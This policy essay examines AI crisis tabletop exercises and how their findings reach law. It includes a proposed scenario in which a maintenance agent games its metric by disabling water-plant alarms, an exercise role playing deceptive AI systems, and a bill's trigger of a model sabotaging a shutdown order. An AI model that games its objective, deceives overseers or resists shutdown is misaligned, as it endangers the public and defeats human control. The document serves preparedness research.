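The organisers built the scenarios around uncertainty about how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead. They chose scenarios that exposed neglected risks, even if those scenarios were unlikely. Participants faced no crisis time pressure and had no rival to respond to, so the day provides little evidence of how Canadian officials would perform in an emergency.

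It is more useful for showing a middle power's position. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think avoiding the worst outcomes will probably require cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies. If the United States and China won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay foundations for agreements that the two countries could join later. They also suggest that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. A workshop can propose such a protocol, but testing whether a rival would recognise an act of sabotage as limited requires an exercise in which someone plays the rival.

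### Players as rivals

In *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight*, Parkes and McQuay (2021) argue that collaborating as a single team, as participants do in the ordinary tabletop format, makes officials more willing to take risks and drop old assumptions. Rival teams, unlike a single team, give players a reason to hide things from each other.

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented AI game of this kind. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules. Two teams represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart that shows which advances depend on which. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out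 the results of all the choices together. The game also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

The preprint *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve recurring storylines. Its findings come from what three senior facilitators remembered, in a structured interview, of 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. A game usually takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Five of the storylines appear below, with ways the rules may have encouraged them.

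| What often happened | How the rules may have contributed |
|---|---|
| Companies raced, and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally | The game is about a race to advanced AI from the start |
| Several teams reached transformative AI at the same time | Every team moves through the same technology tree, one turn at a time |
| Governments reacted late | Two policy actions per turn leave little room for prevention |
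| The losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI | Players don't have to live with the war after the game ends |
| Teams spied on each other and stole models or research secrets | Cyber power is one of the few resources every team has |

The storylines could still be realistic despite these effects, since real companies do race each other and real officials have more problems than they have time to handle. But 43 games with similar rules are much weaker evidence of how states behave than 43 independent observations would be.

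The facilitators acknowledge several limits. They designed the game mainly for teaching, and partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The facilitators also warn that anyone with only public information may misunderstand what is happening inside companies and governments, which would apply to most people who write or play such a game.

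Running the game made its organisers more worried that fear of losing an AI race could cause a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese lead if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Good endings almost always required coordination between teams with strong reasons to compete, and teams usually achieved it only when a government imposed it by partnering with companies or nationalising them. Deception was common even after teams signed an agreement.

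The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has also used rival roles. In its exercise, one player acts as the AI systems. This gives the other players an opponent that can plan and deceive, but its plans reflect a human's idea of what an AI would want. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors about a race between the United States and China, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The story follows one course of events before splitting into two endings, so it doesn't show how often the exercises ended in either way.

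### Seven cells

Cybersecurity agencies already run exercises with many participants. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 people from governments, EU bodies and companies took part in a two-day exercise on attacks against railways and ports in June 2026. Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks* reports that it tested the EU's existing plan for who does what at technical, operational and political levels. EU Cyber Direct's *Tabletop Exercise on European Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes a smaller, half-day exercise in Brussels with national governments, companies, NATO, lawyers and civil society. The US cyber agency ran AI exercises with foreign partners in 2024.

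A large exercise doesn't guarantee coordination. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which one observer found that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined from home, and the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. These difficulties are inconvenient for organisers but realistic for a crisis, so a joint AI exercise should keep at least some teams in their own capitals.

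The design below has 24 players: four for each of four governments, three for each of two companies and two for an international body. Every player represents an organisation, unlike in most of the discussion in Munich. State A and state C are rival AI powers. Sefton, an AI company in state A, sells an agent that schedules maintenance at water plants in several countries.

| Cell | Position | What only this cell knows at the start |
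|---|---|---|
| State A | Hosts Sefton | Officials have drafted an order to cut off foreign access to Sefton's models |
| State B | Its water companies use Sefton's agent | Hospitals in two towns have admitted 400 people with the same stomach illness, and nine have died |
| State C | Hosts Marlow, Sefton's competitor | Its intelligence service has read some of Sefton's internal messages |
| State D | A small ally of A that also uses the agent | Its water companies have dismissed the night staff who could run the plants by hand |
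| Sefton | Can stop the agent anywhere within minutes | The agent has switched off alarms at six water companies in state B |
| Marlow | Sells a similar agent | Its own agent did the same thing in a test last month |
| International body | Can call meetings and circulate warnings, but can't give orders | An anonymous engineer has reported "a problem with alarms", without naming a company |

In the exercise's ground truth, customers judge the agent partly by how many night call-outs it avoids, and it has learned to avoid them by switching off alarms. A contaminated supply then went unnoticed. There was no attack, although several cells will have reason to suspect one.

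Participants have unequal information, as they would in a real case. Anyone who saw all seven entries in the last column would quickly understand the crisis. Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes the "fragmented visibility" that different groups have into AI-enabled cyberattacks, and finds that the main governance gap is in evidence about actual misuse.

Every participant should be able to trust the control team. States A and C would each worry about a team appointed by the other, so someone from a country that isn't playing should lead it, and each of the seven participating organisations should send one member. These seven read the whole ground truth beforehand, may object to facts that seem unfair or absurd, and then stay away from their own cell. At the end of each turn, every cell secretly writes down two actions, as in Intelligence Rising, and the control team works out the combined results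 from a list of likely effects that it prepared in advance. The team should log every message, since seven cells can form 21 pairs and no facilitator can listen to all of them.

**Rules on secrets.** Participants would agree to these before anyone writes the scenario:

- The exercise uses fictional states and public technical knowledge. Nobody brings classified material or an unpatched flaw in a real product.
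- Players may withhold facts from other cells or mislead them, but they tell the control team and write down why.
- If a player lets slip a real secret, the discussion stops and the notetaker deletes it.
- Only the control team sees the whole scenario. France's cybersecurity agency did this for a crisis exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) carries the instruction "Do not distribute to the players".
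- Every message carries an exercise label that survives copying and forwarding.

The last rule matters more when the messages go to several governments. In November 1979, a recorded attack scenario went by mistake to recipients outside the headquarters of North America's air defence command, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

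The control team should own the shared report and publish it. Governments and companies would get two weeks to correct facts and remove real secrets, but they couldn't remove mention of a gap just because it embarrassed them. If state A rejected a conclusion, the control team would print its objection in the report. The Canadian workshop is a partial precedent, because participants could comment on a draft but didn't have to endorse the final text. It also used the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Each cell would also receive a private annex on its own performance. Without that, Sefton would have good reason to stay away from an exercise that showed its weaknesses to Marlow.

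### One warning crosses a border

On Monday at 09:00, Sefton's monitoring team tells its managers about the alarms in state B. At the same time, state B's health ministry hears about the illness, which its doctors blame on food. Sefton must decide whether to stop the agent, whom to tell and how much to admit before it knows whether anyone is hurt.

With good criteria, Sefton and the governments could tell when such a case needs an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, arranged as a series of gates. Each incident is placed in one of three categories: escalate (governments must coordinate), alert (the incident calls for sharing information or offering help) or discard (no international response is needed). The table applies the most relevant gates to what Sefton knows, what state B knows and the two sets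 of facts combined.

| Gate | Sefton's facts alone | State B's facts alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI a cause? | Yes, of the silent alarms | No sign of it | Probably |
| Does the case need immediate escalation, for example because the developer has lost control? | No, Sefton can still stop the agent | Not reached | No |
| Does it share a cause with other incidents? | Yes, at six companies | Not reached | Yes |
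| Is the harm severe? | None known | Not reached | Yes, nine deaths and 400 people in hospital |
| Does containment need several countries? | Apparently not | Not reached | Yes, the supplier, the patients and other customers are in different states |
| Is it a near miss that reveals a wider fault? | Yes | Not reached | Already escalated |
| **Result** | **Alert** | **Discard** | **Escalate** |

The same event can therefore fall into all three categories on the same morning. "Discard" means only that state B's officials have no reason to treat the outbreak as an AI incident; the state can still care for its patients. Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem detection asymmetry. The developer usually sees the hazard first but has the least incentive to report it, while those who could recognise the harm can't see what caused it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger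 an international response?*, add that a trigger works only if it's clear who has which data at each point.

Existing laws might not close this gap. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, most reporting duties begin only after harm occurs, as Gomez and colleagues point out, and Sefton knows of no harm. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of international health rules, which require even a single case of smallpox to be reported, whatever happens next. But their own list of automatic triggers covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control, so it would also miss Sefton's alarms.

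The criteria are untested in a real emergency. Gomez and colleagues applied them to ten past incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They chose and judged the incidents themselves, and they say that tabletop exercises with several kinds of participant would strengthen the findings. This exercise could test the criteria if every cell classified the case in writing at the end of each turn, before seeing the others' answers. If two cells with the same facts reach different results, the wording of a gate is probably too loose.

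**The route of the warning.** Suppose Sefton's warning goes to state A's AI institute, then to state A's foreign ministry, state B's foreign ministry and finally state B's health ministry. If each of the four handoffs takes nine hours, the warning arrives after 36 hours, about as long as OpenAI's email went unread in Australia. If Sefton writes to the health ministry directly, the warning could arrive the same morning, but state A then learns from a foreign government that one of its companies may have caused deaths. Sefton could avoid both problems by telling state A's institute and state B's health ministry at the same time. A common form would help, and the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers one with 29 criteria. In the first hour, six lines would probably be enough: which product, where, what it did, whether it is still doing it, how to stop it and whom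 to call.

**The host's power.** State A could also issue the order it has drafted. This has a precedent. By July 2026 the US government had directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those on the company's own staff, which in effect disabled the models for every customer (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In the exercise, such an order stops the harm in state B within minutes but leaves state D's water plants with nobody to run them that night. State D's players should hear about the order only when it takes effect, unless someone in state A thinks to warn them. The organisers of an exercise for state A alone could easily record the order as a success.

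State C knows about the alarms because it has been reading Sefton's messages. If it tells state B before state A does, state B may conclude that state A was hiding the truth, or that the whole affair was deliberate. State A could reduce this risk by calling state C, which also needs to hear that Marlow's agent may have the same fault. But state C can't easily admit that it already knows about the alarms.

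The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Washington called the accompanying talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. The names may differ only because of diplomatic preference, but a channel for superintelligence would handle different calls from one for AI in general. A call about faulty water alarms in a third country, for example, might fall outside a channel for superintelligence. Organisers could run two versions of the exercise, one in which the channel works and one in which nobody at the other end has authority to answer for six hours. In both, players should have to state what they would tell a rival, who would clear the wording and whether the rival may pass the warning on to its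 own companies.

### A draft agreement in the drawer

By Tuesday the governments will want some kind of joint response. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China makes global rules on advanced AI nearly impossible in normal times, but that a crisis might briefly make them possible. They want governments to prepare modular agreements, "red lines" and formal crisis mandates for AI institutes in advance. They also recommend back-channels between diplomats and between technical experts.

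The paper's historical cases give the idea some support. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a new international board and stricter rules for banks, and the response drew on existing institutions. But disasters that led to reforms are easier to remember than disasters that produced nothing. The paper treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning and concedes that crises don't reliably produce good governance. State A's draft order shows another possible outcome, in which a frightened host government cuts everyone off because that seems quicker than negotiating.

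Chatham House expects complete improvisation to take too long in an AI crisis, and the exercise can easily test part of that argument. In half of the runs, the international body starts with a one-page draft agreement. The draft requires a host state to pass on a company's warning within six hours and to notify customers' governments before it cuts off access. In return, the harmed state protects the company's technical secrets. In the other runs, the players have to write their own agreement. Notetakers record how long it takes until state B knows about the alarms and until all four governments agree on a first joint step. If groups with the draft spend the whole afternoon amending it, a ready-made text may save less time than Chatham House's argument suggests.

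### Harm without a starting date

Sefton's case conveniently has an identifiable start. Gomez and colleagues found that their criteria work worst on what they call standing conditions, ongoing harms spread across large populations with no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because such harm is always present in many countries, a cross-border criterion would trigger escalation every day, and officials would soon ignore it.

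One suggestion is to borrow a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. For an AI product, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Suppose 70 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot normally show signs of serious distress, and the companies and governments agree to act if the figure stays above 90 for two weeks. If the figure rose to 95 after an update and stayed there for two weeks, that would count as an incident, even though nobody could identify the first victim.

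This needs shared definitions and continuous data, and Gomez and colleagues say that neither exists yet. A second scenario could show players why that matters. Sefton and Marlow would each report distress among their users, but Sefton would count worrying conversations and Marlow would count people. The four governments would have an hour to decide which product, if either, had become more dangerous.

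## What earlier exercises show about accuracy and follow-up

AI exercises have produced long lists of gaps, but no AI crisis on the scale of their scenarios has tested whether the lists are right. Pandemic exercises allow a better check. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016, the United States did so in August 2019, and both countries confirmed their first cases of COVID-19 in January 2020.

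### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus, including ministers, health officials, members of eight local emergency partnerships and staff from six prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes a three-day command post exercise, in which participants worked where they would in a real pandemic, contacted each other by email and telephone, and met in real time. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

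The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived.

Public Health England concluded that the UK's command structures were sound, but that its plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. The national strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plans and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. Their doubts proved right in spring 2020, when English hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes, many of which were short of staff, tests and protective equipment.

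Starting the exercise in week seven hid a different problem. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) points out that players had to treat the sick and keep services running, but had no chance to practise stopping the virus at the outset. The Inquiry found that nobody in the UK had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown before the pandemic.

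The Inquiry's timeline lists 13 important UK exercises between 2003 and 2018. Six dealt with pandemic influenza and five with the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, but officials never rehearsed a coronavirus pandemic. Nobody in the health department compared the results of Cygnus with those of Alice, a MERS exercise held the same year, and asked how to slow a new disease that spread widely. South Korea and Taiwan, which had experienced real outbreaks of these viruses, were much better prepared to test and isolate people.

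### What became of the 22 lessons

Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, three years and eight months after the exercise, the UK had completed eight of them. Scotland had completed 14 by the time COVID-19 arrived.

The work faded. In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then left both ideas out of its work plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him.

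Several officials blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The Inquiry accepts that it did, but concludes that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Ministers also told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer left the government with about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy, and other witnesses said it had improved knowledge of supply chains.

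Counting completed lessons can be misleading because some lessons matter more than others. None of Cygnus's eight objectives concerned testing or contact tracing. Completing all 22 lessons would have helped care homes and mortuaries, but probably wouldn't have given the UK a mass testing system.

Few people outside government could press for action. Only eight of the country's 42 local emergency partnerships had taken part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020. In 2022, it learned that Alice had taken place.

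### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise was larger. After two tabletop exercises and a seminar, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day functional exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private partners. In the scenario, tourists carry a new bird flu virus out of China, and the first American case is detected in Chicago. The functional exercise started at the point in the scenario 47 days after that detection, when forecasts were for 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

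The table sets findings from HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) against what happened a few months later.

| Finding in 2019 | Events in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS had to lead the response but could not assign tasks to other departments | FEMA took over coordination in March |
| FEMA's disaster fund was probably unavailable, because the law's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics | The president declared an emergency under that law in March, and every state later received a major disaster declaration |
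| HHS would need more than $10 billion in new money immediately | Congress approved about $8 billion in early March and far more later |
| The country lacked factories and raw materials for masks, needles, vaccines and drugs, and imports would fall short | Hospitals ran short of protective equipment, and the government flew in supplies from abroad |

The supply finding proved the most accurate. FEMA later reported that its airlift had delivered about 1.73 billion items of protective equipment and medical supplies in 92 days. The agency conceded that the shortage had exposed how little it understood about supply chains.

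The finding about the disaster fund turned out to be wrong. Players had correctly noticed that the law was unclear, but the president resolved the question in the opposite way to the one the report described as likely. When players in an AI exercise say that the government has no power to disconnect a data centre, organisers should ask lawyers whether that is true.

The American scenario was easier to handle than COVID-19, partly because it involved influenza. The government had a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose, although it did not match the virus, and one class of existing antiviral drugs worked. Neither was available against the new coronavirus. The exercise also started on day 47 of the scenario, so participants skipped the first search for cases. In February 2020, faulty federal test kits kept most state laboratories from doing that search.

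The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons, according to HuffPost. There was not much time, since HHS dated the after-action report January 2020. No government could have built mask factories in the five months after the exercise, though officials could have agreed who would lead and whose briefings the White House should use. (Both HHS and FEMA had sent it briefings during the exercise, which confused participants.)

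### Who keeps track

There seems to be no American count like the one for Cygnus. In May 2020, GAO reported that FEMA had no formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions and had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of disasters from 2017 to 2019. Yet FEMA instructs other organizations in its own doctrine to track corrective actions until they are complete. The reviews were of real disasters, not exercises.

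The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, has since introduced an improvement programme and a system for resolving issues, according to Legis1's summary of a 2026 Congressional Research Service report. Congressional researchers still see gaps. FEMA does not publish the results of its National Level Exercises, the large federal exercises it holds every two years. HHS and the Department of Energy run their own large exercises and are not required to coordinate them with FEMA's, so one department can easily rediscover a problem that another has already recorded.

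In the UK, the Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also called for a published report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months setting out who will do what.

The UK ran Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, with thousands of participants. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records, the scenario used a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and the three main days covered emergence, containment and mitigation. Players therefore had to handle the early stage of an outbreak, which Cygnus left out. But Pegasus still used a single disease, and ministers could only say that the lessons would apply to other diseases.

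Early findings from Pegasus informed the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. The plans include better mass testing and contact tracing services and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals, according to National Health Executive. The government also tracks its commitments to the Inquiry on a dashboard.

Publication has been slower. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so a three-month limit would have expired in early February. The government scheduled the full report for winter 2026, after a phase on recovery. The delay is defensible if the recovery phase counts as part of the exercise, and officials did use the early findings within five months. But in the meantime, outsiders could not check whether the new strategy had left any findings out.

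### Do exercises improve performance?

Evaluators commonly ask participants at the end of an exercise whether they know more and feel better prepared, and participants usually say yes. Their answers measure confidence, which can rise even if the plan has not improved. After-action reports are not much more reliable. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that there is no standard method for these reviews and that worries about liability and politics make them less candid.

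Performance in a real emergency would be a better measure, but emergencies are rare and differ from the exercises that preceded them. The effect of an exercise is also hard to separate from other influences. A researcher who found that British departments coped better than expected in 2020 might credit Exercise Cygnus even if the cause was the staff recruited for Brexit. Organisations that volunteer for exercises may also have been better prepared to begin with.

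Small, specific skills can be tested more fairly. Suppose a health ministry has 40 hospitals and randomly picks 20 for a tabletop exercise on an AI agent loose in their networks. Three months later, an evaluator calls all 40 without warning, gives a clearly labelled practice report of the same kind of incident, and records how long it takes to reach someone who can order a disconnection. If the typical time is 40 minutes in the trained hospitals and 90 in the others, the exercise probably helped. The result would be weak evidence of how the same hospitals would handle a month without their networks.

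### What a result is evidence of

An exercise can reveal facts about real plans, and it can show how certain people reason in a given situation. The events of the story come from the organisers, so they provide no evidence about how likely such events are. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion produced statements of several kinds:

| Statement | What it is evidence of | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The national strategy refers to bodies that no longer exist | A fault in a real document | Read the document |
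| Players are unsure whether disaster law covers a pandemic | Uncertainty among the officials present | Ask government lawyers |
| Players would move hospital patients into social care | Their reasoning in this scenario | Repeat the exercise with other players and different facts |
| 586,000 Americans would die | The organisers' assumption | Consult research on epidemics |

Public reaction is easy to misjudge in an exercise. Players in Cygnus considered mass burials and rationing hospital treatment. Public Health England admitted that they relied on unsupported assumptions about how people would respond, partly because the exercise had no rolling news coverage. The exercise on Linnet, the fictional chatbot, would have the same weakness. Its bishop and petition organiser can give their opinion of a government statement, but they can't show what 30 million users would do.

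An exercise's failure to report a gap is weak evidence that none exists. Participants in Cygnus didn't have to organise mass testing, so the exercise didn't reveal any problems with it.

### Players, organisers and repeated runs

Organisers influence findings through the people they invite and the story they write. In Cygnus, private care providers would have had to take hospital patients, but they could not contribute to the discussion of the results. In the NTI and Munich Security Conference exercise of February 2022, 22 senior leaders faced a pandemic that began as a state's secret attack on another country's cattle. The attacker used cyber-interference to hide its role, and poor intelligence delayed the discovery. The participants found that the world was bad at tracing outbreaks of unknown origin, that cyber risks to biological research were growing, and that governments neglected intelligence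 on biological threats. The organisers had written each of these problems into the plot, though all of them may be real. NTI also drafted the recommendations independently.

Government organisers have interests too. HHS designed and managed Crimson Contagion and wrote the report, which concluded that HHS needed more authority and money. Events in 2020 gave that conclusion some support, but a report from FEMA might have proposed a different lead agency. The same caution applies when an AI company or a campaign group pays for an exercise. Organisers should say who paid, who chose the scenario and who wrote the conclusions. The Inquiry suggests that a "red team" of outside experts challenge the design, which is most useful before the exercise begins.

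Repeated runs help with some of this. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down infected machinery, but four groups are too few to be conclusive. If only half of all such groups would want this, four groups would still all agree one time in 16, while ten would all agree only about one time in a thousand. This assumes that the groups are independent, so ten groups drawn from the same few offices would give organisers weaker evidence.

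Repeating an exercise does not correct a fault in its scenario. Ten runs of Cygnus would each have shown that social care was short of capacity, but players would not have tried to trace contacts in any of them.

### Language models as players

Language models can play a crisis game hundreds of times without taking up ministers' time. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports on researchers who tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in invented international crises. The models could reason about what their opponents were thinking. They also often escalated, and the games usually included nuclear explosions.

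The scenarios were extreme, with many governments facing a first strike or annihilation, and the researchers didn't use the companies' best models. Semafor cautions against applying the results to the real world. Other results vary with the set-up. A 2024 study also found escalation and occasional nuclear use, but in preliminary experiments from 2026, AI players sometimes avoided war until researchers changed a game objective, according to Eurasia Review.

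If a small change in the instructions can start a simulated war, a thousand runs mainly show how the model responds to those instructions. They also provide far fewer than a thousand independent opinions, because the same model made every decision. Escalation is therefore a reason not to treat models as stand-ins for officials, but a model that always kept the peace would be no better evidence of what a cabinet would do.

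Models also can't provide much of what exercises are for. Officials in Cygnus revealed that their organisations depended on colleagues' memories of 2009, information no model could have had. And if models took the officials' places, the people who have to work together in a crisis wouldn't get to know each other. Models are more useful for preparation. A control team could have a model play each cell in a draft scenario to find injects that contradict the ground truth, or clues that reveal the culprit too soon, and fix them before the officials arrive.

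### Exercises mistaken for foreknowledge or fact

In March 2021, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise in which terrorists release an engineered monkeypox virus in a fictional country in May 2022. A real outbreak of monkeypox, now called mpox, spread internationally that month. People on social media took the published scenario as proof that someone had planned the outbreak. The real virus was not engineered and killed far fewer people than the 270 million who die in the scenario.

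Such coincidences are less remarkable than they look. Suppose organisers publish 20 scenarios on different diseases, and each disease has a 5% chance of causing a newsworthy outbreak around the date in its story. The chance of at least one match is about 64%. AI exercises are just as prone to chance matches, since many are set in the near future and use the threats that experts discuss most. Organisers can limit the damage from a match by using fictional companies and vague dates, and by publishing their reasons for choosing a scenario before anything like it happens.

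Exercise material can also be mistaken for fact, as the recorded attack scenario was in 1979. Eurasia Review reports that none of the American aircraft that took off carried nuclear weapons and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. AI tools could make such mistakes harder to catch. One assistant might summarise an invented missile strike, a second might turn the summary into a briefing, and a third might use the briefing to propose a response. If the exercise label is lost between steps, the officer at the end sees three reports that agree because they all derive from the same fictional event.

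The article recommends testing for this by removing a label to see who notices. It also recommends giving AI tools limited permissions that expire when the exercise ends. Both are sensible for exercises on rogue agents, because the fictional alerts would look much like real ones.

Governments outside an exercise can also misread it. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. Several governments planning to rehearse cutting off a rival government's AI company from its customers should tell that government the dates beforehand.

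## From an exercise finding to a law

American officials have already turned one pair of AI exercises into a published response plan. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 specialists from governments and companies to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise on a cyberattack involving an AI system. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent people too, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Clayton Romans of CISA told Axios that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to call at the companies, and the companies whom to call in government.

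CISA held a second exercise that September. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and infrastructure operators used it to test a draft playbook. The final version, which CISA published in January 2025, sets out what information about an AI-related cyber incident is worth sharing, how to send it to CISA and what CISA will do with it.

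Within seven months, the exercises had produced contacts and a common procedure, but they had not changed anyone's legal position. As of December 2026, companies still shared information under the playbook only if they chose to, and it gave CISA no power to make them stop a system. No statute appears to have made any part of the playbook compulsory. OpenAI took part in the June exercise, but its account of its first response to the Hugging Face break-in two years later mentions no public authority. The company may have told CISA without saying so, though the playbook did not require it to report the break-in.

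### Matching the gap to an instrument

A voluntary playbook is a reasonable remedy when nobody knows whom to call, but it does little when a company would rather stay silent. Someone therefore has to decide what kind of gap the exercise found before drafting a law. The hospital exercise, in which an AI agent operates outside human control in a hospital's network, could reveal all four common kinds.

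| Gap | Finding from the hospital exercise | Instrument | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The ministry has no contact at the AI company | A playbook or an agreement; no new law | CISA's playbook |
| Duty | The company knows about the agent for two days before it tells anyone | A law with a reporting deadline | California's SB 53 |
| Authority | The lawyer thinks the ministry can't order a private hospital off the network | A law that names the official, the trigger and the limits | The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress |
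| Money | The hospital has no backup for electronic prescriptions | A budget line or a reserve fund | The £100 million for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab |

Government lawyers should check the finding at this point, because players are sometimes wrong about the law, as they were about FEMA's disaster fund in Crimson Contagion. The duty may also already exist but not be carried out. *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum required American agencies to update the cybersecurity plans for 16 infrastructure sectors every two years, but some sectors had gone more than a decade without an update. Warner's bill would write the two-year cycle into law, set a first deadline of nine months and have CISA send each plan to Congress within a month of finishing it. Sending the plans to Congress may matter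 most, because it lets someone outside the agencies notice when one is missing.

Drafting raises questions that players could skip. Suppose the hospital finding becomes this clause: "The minister may order a hospital to disconnect an AI system for up to 72 hours if the national cybersecurity agency certifies a danger to patients. The hospital may appeal but must comply meanwhile." The organisers then run the exercise again with this clause and a hospital lawyer whose job is to defeat the order. On Tuesday the minister orders the first hospital to disconnect the agent. By Thursday morning the agent is active in two more, and the minister needs a new certificate and a new order for each, because the clause covers hospitals but not the company that runs the agent. The drafters can correct that in an afternoon. CISA's second exercise tested a playbook in the same way, but it is more important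 to test a draft law because a law is much harder to change later.

### Laws that require exercises

Congress has also made exercises a legal duty. The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Exercise Program* requires CISA to test the national plan for cyber incidents with exercises based on current risks. Where practicable, these must simulate the partial or complete loss of a government or infrastructure network. CISA must also offer model exercises that states and companies can adapt. The programme would easily cover an agent that disables a power company, but not a petition to save a chatbot or an agent that quietly reads health statistics.

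The statute calls for prompt after-action reports but sets no deadline, and it doesn't require CISA to publish them or anyone to carry out the corrections. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, under which FEMA holds a national exercise every two years, does require FEMA to track corrective actions. Fourteen years later, GAO found that the agency had no formal mechanism for doing so. A legal duty to follow up does little if nobody outside the agency checks compliance, so a new statute on AI exercises should at least set a deadline for publishing reports and name an official who must respond to each finding.

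Under California's *Government Code section 11549.65*, the state's Office of Emergency Services analyses threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, and gives the analysis to the governor. The office could send an exercise report with this analysis.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. RAND's players had wanted to shut down infected machinery but doubted that the government could, so the bill addresses a gap already found in exercises. No one has publicly said that an exercise inspired it.

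The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have CISA write rules requiring certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The companies would operate these controls themselves, but the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to use them.

The act would cover a company only if its system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test is read narrowly, a company that releases a model in March 2027 might not be covered until January 2028, however dangerous the model is, because the model earned nothing in 2026. CISA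 would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could close this gap then.

**What triggers an order.** The department must first determine that one of four things has happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
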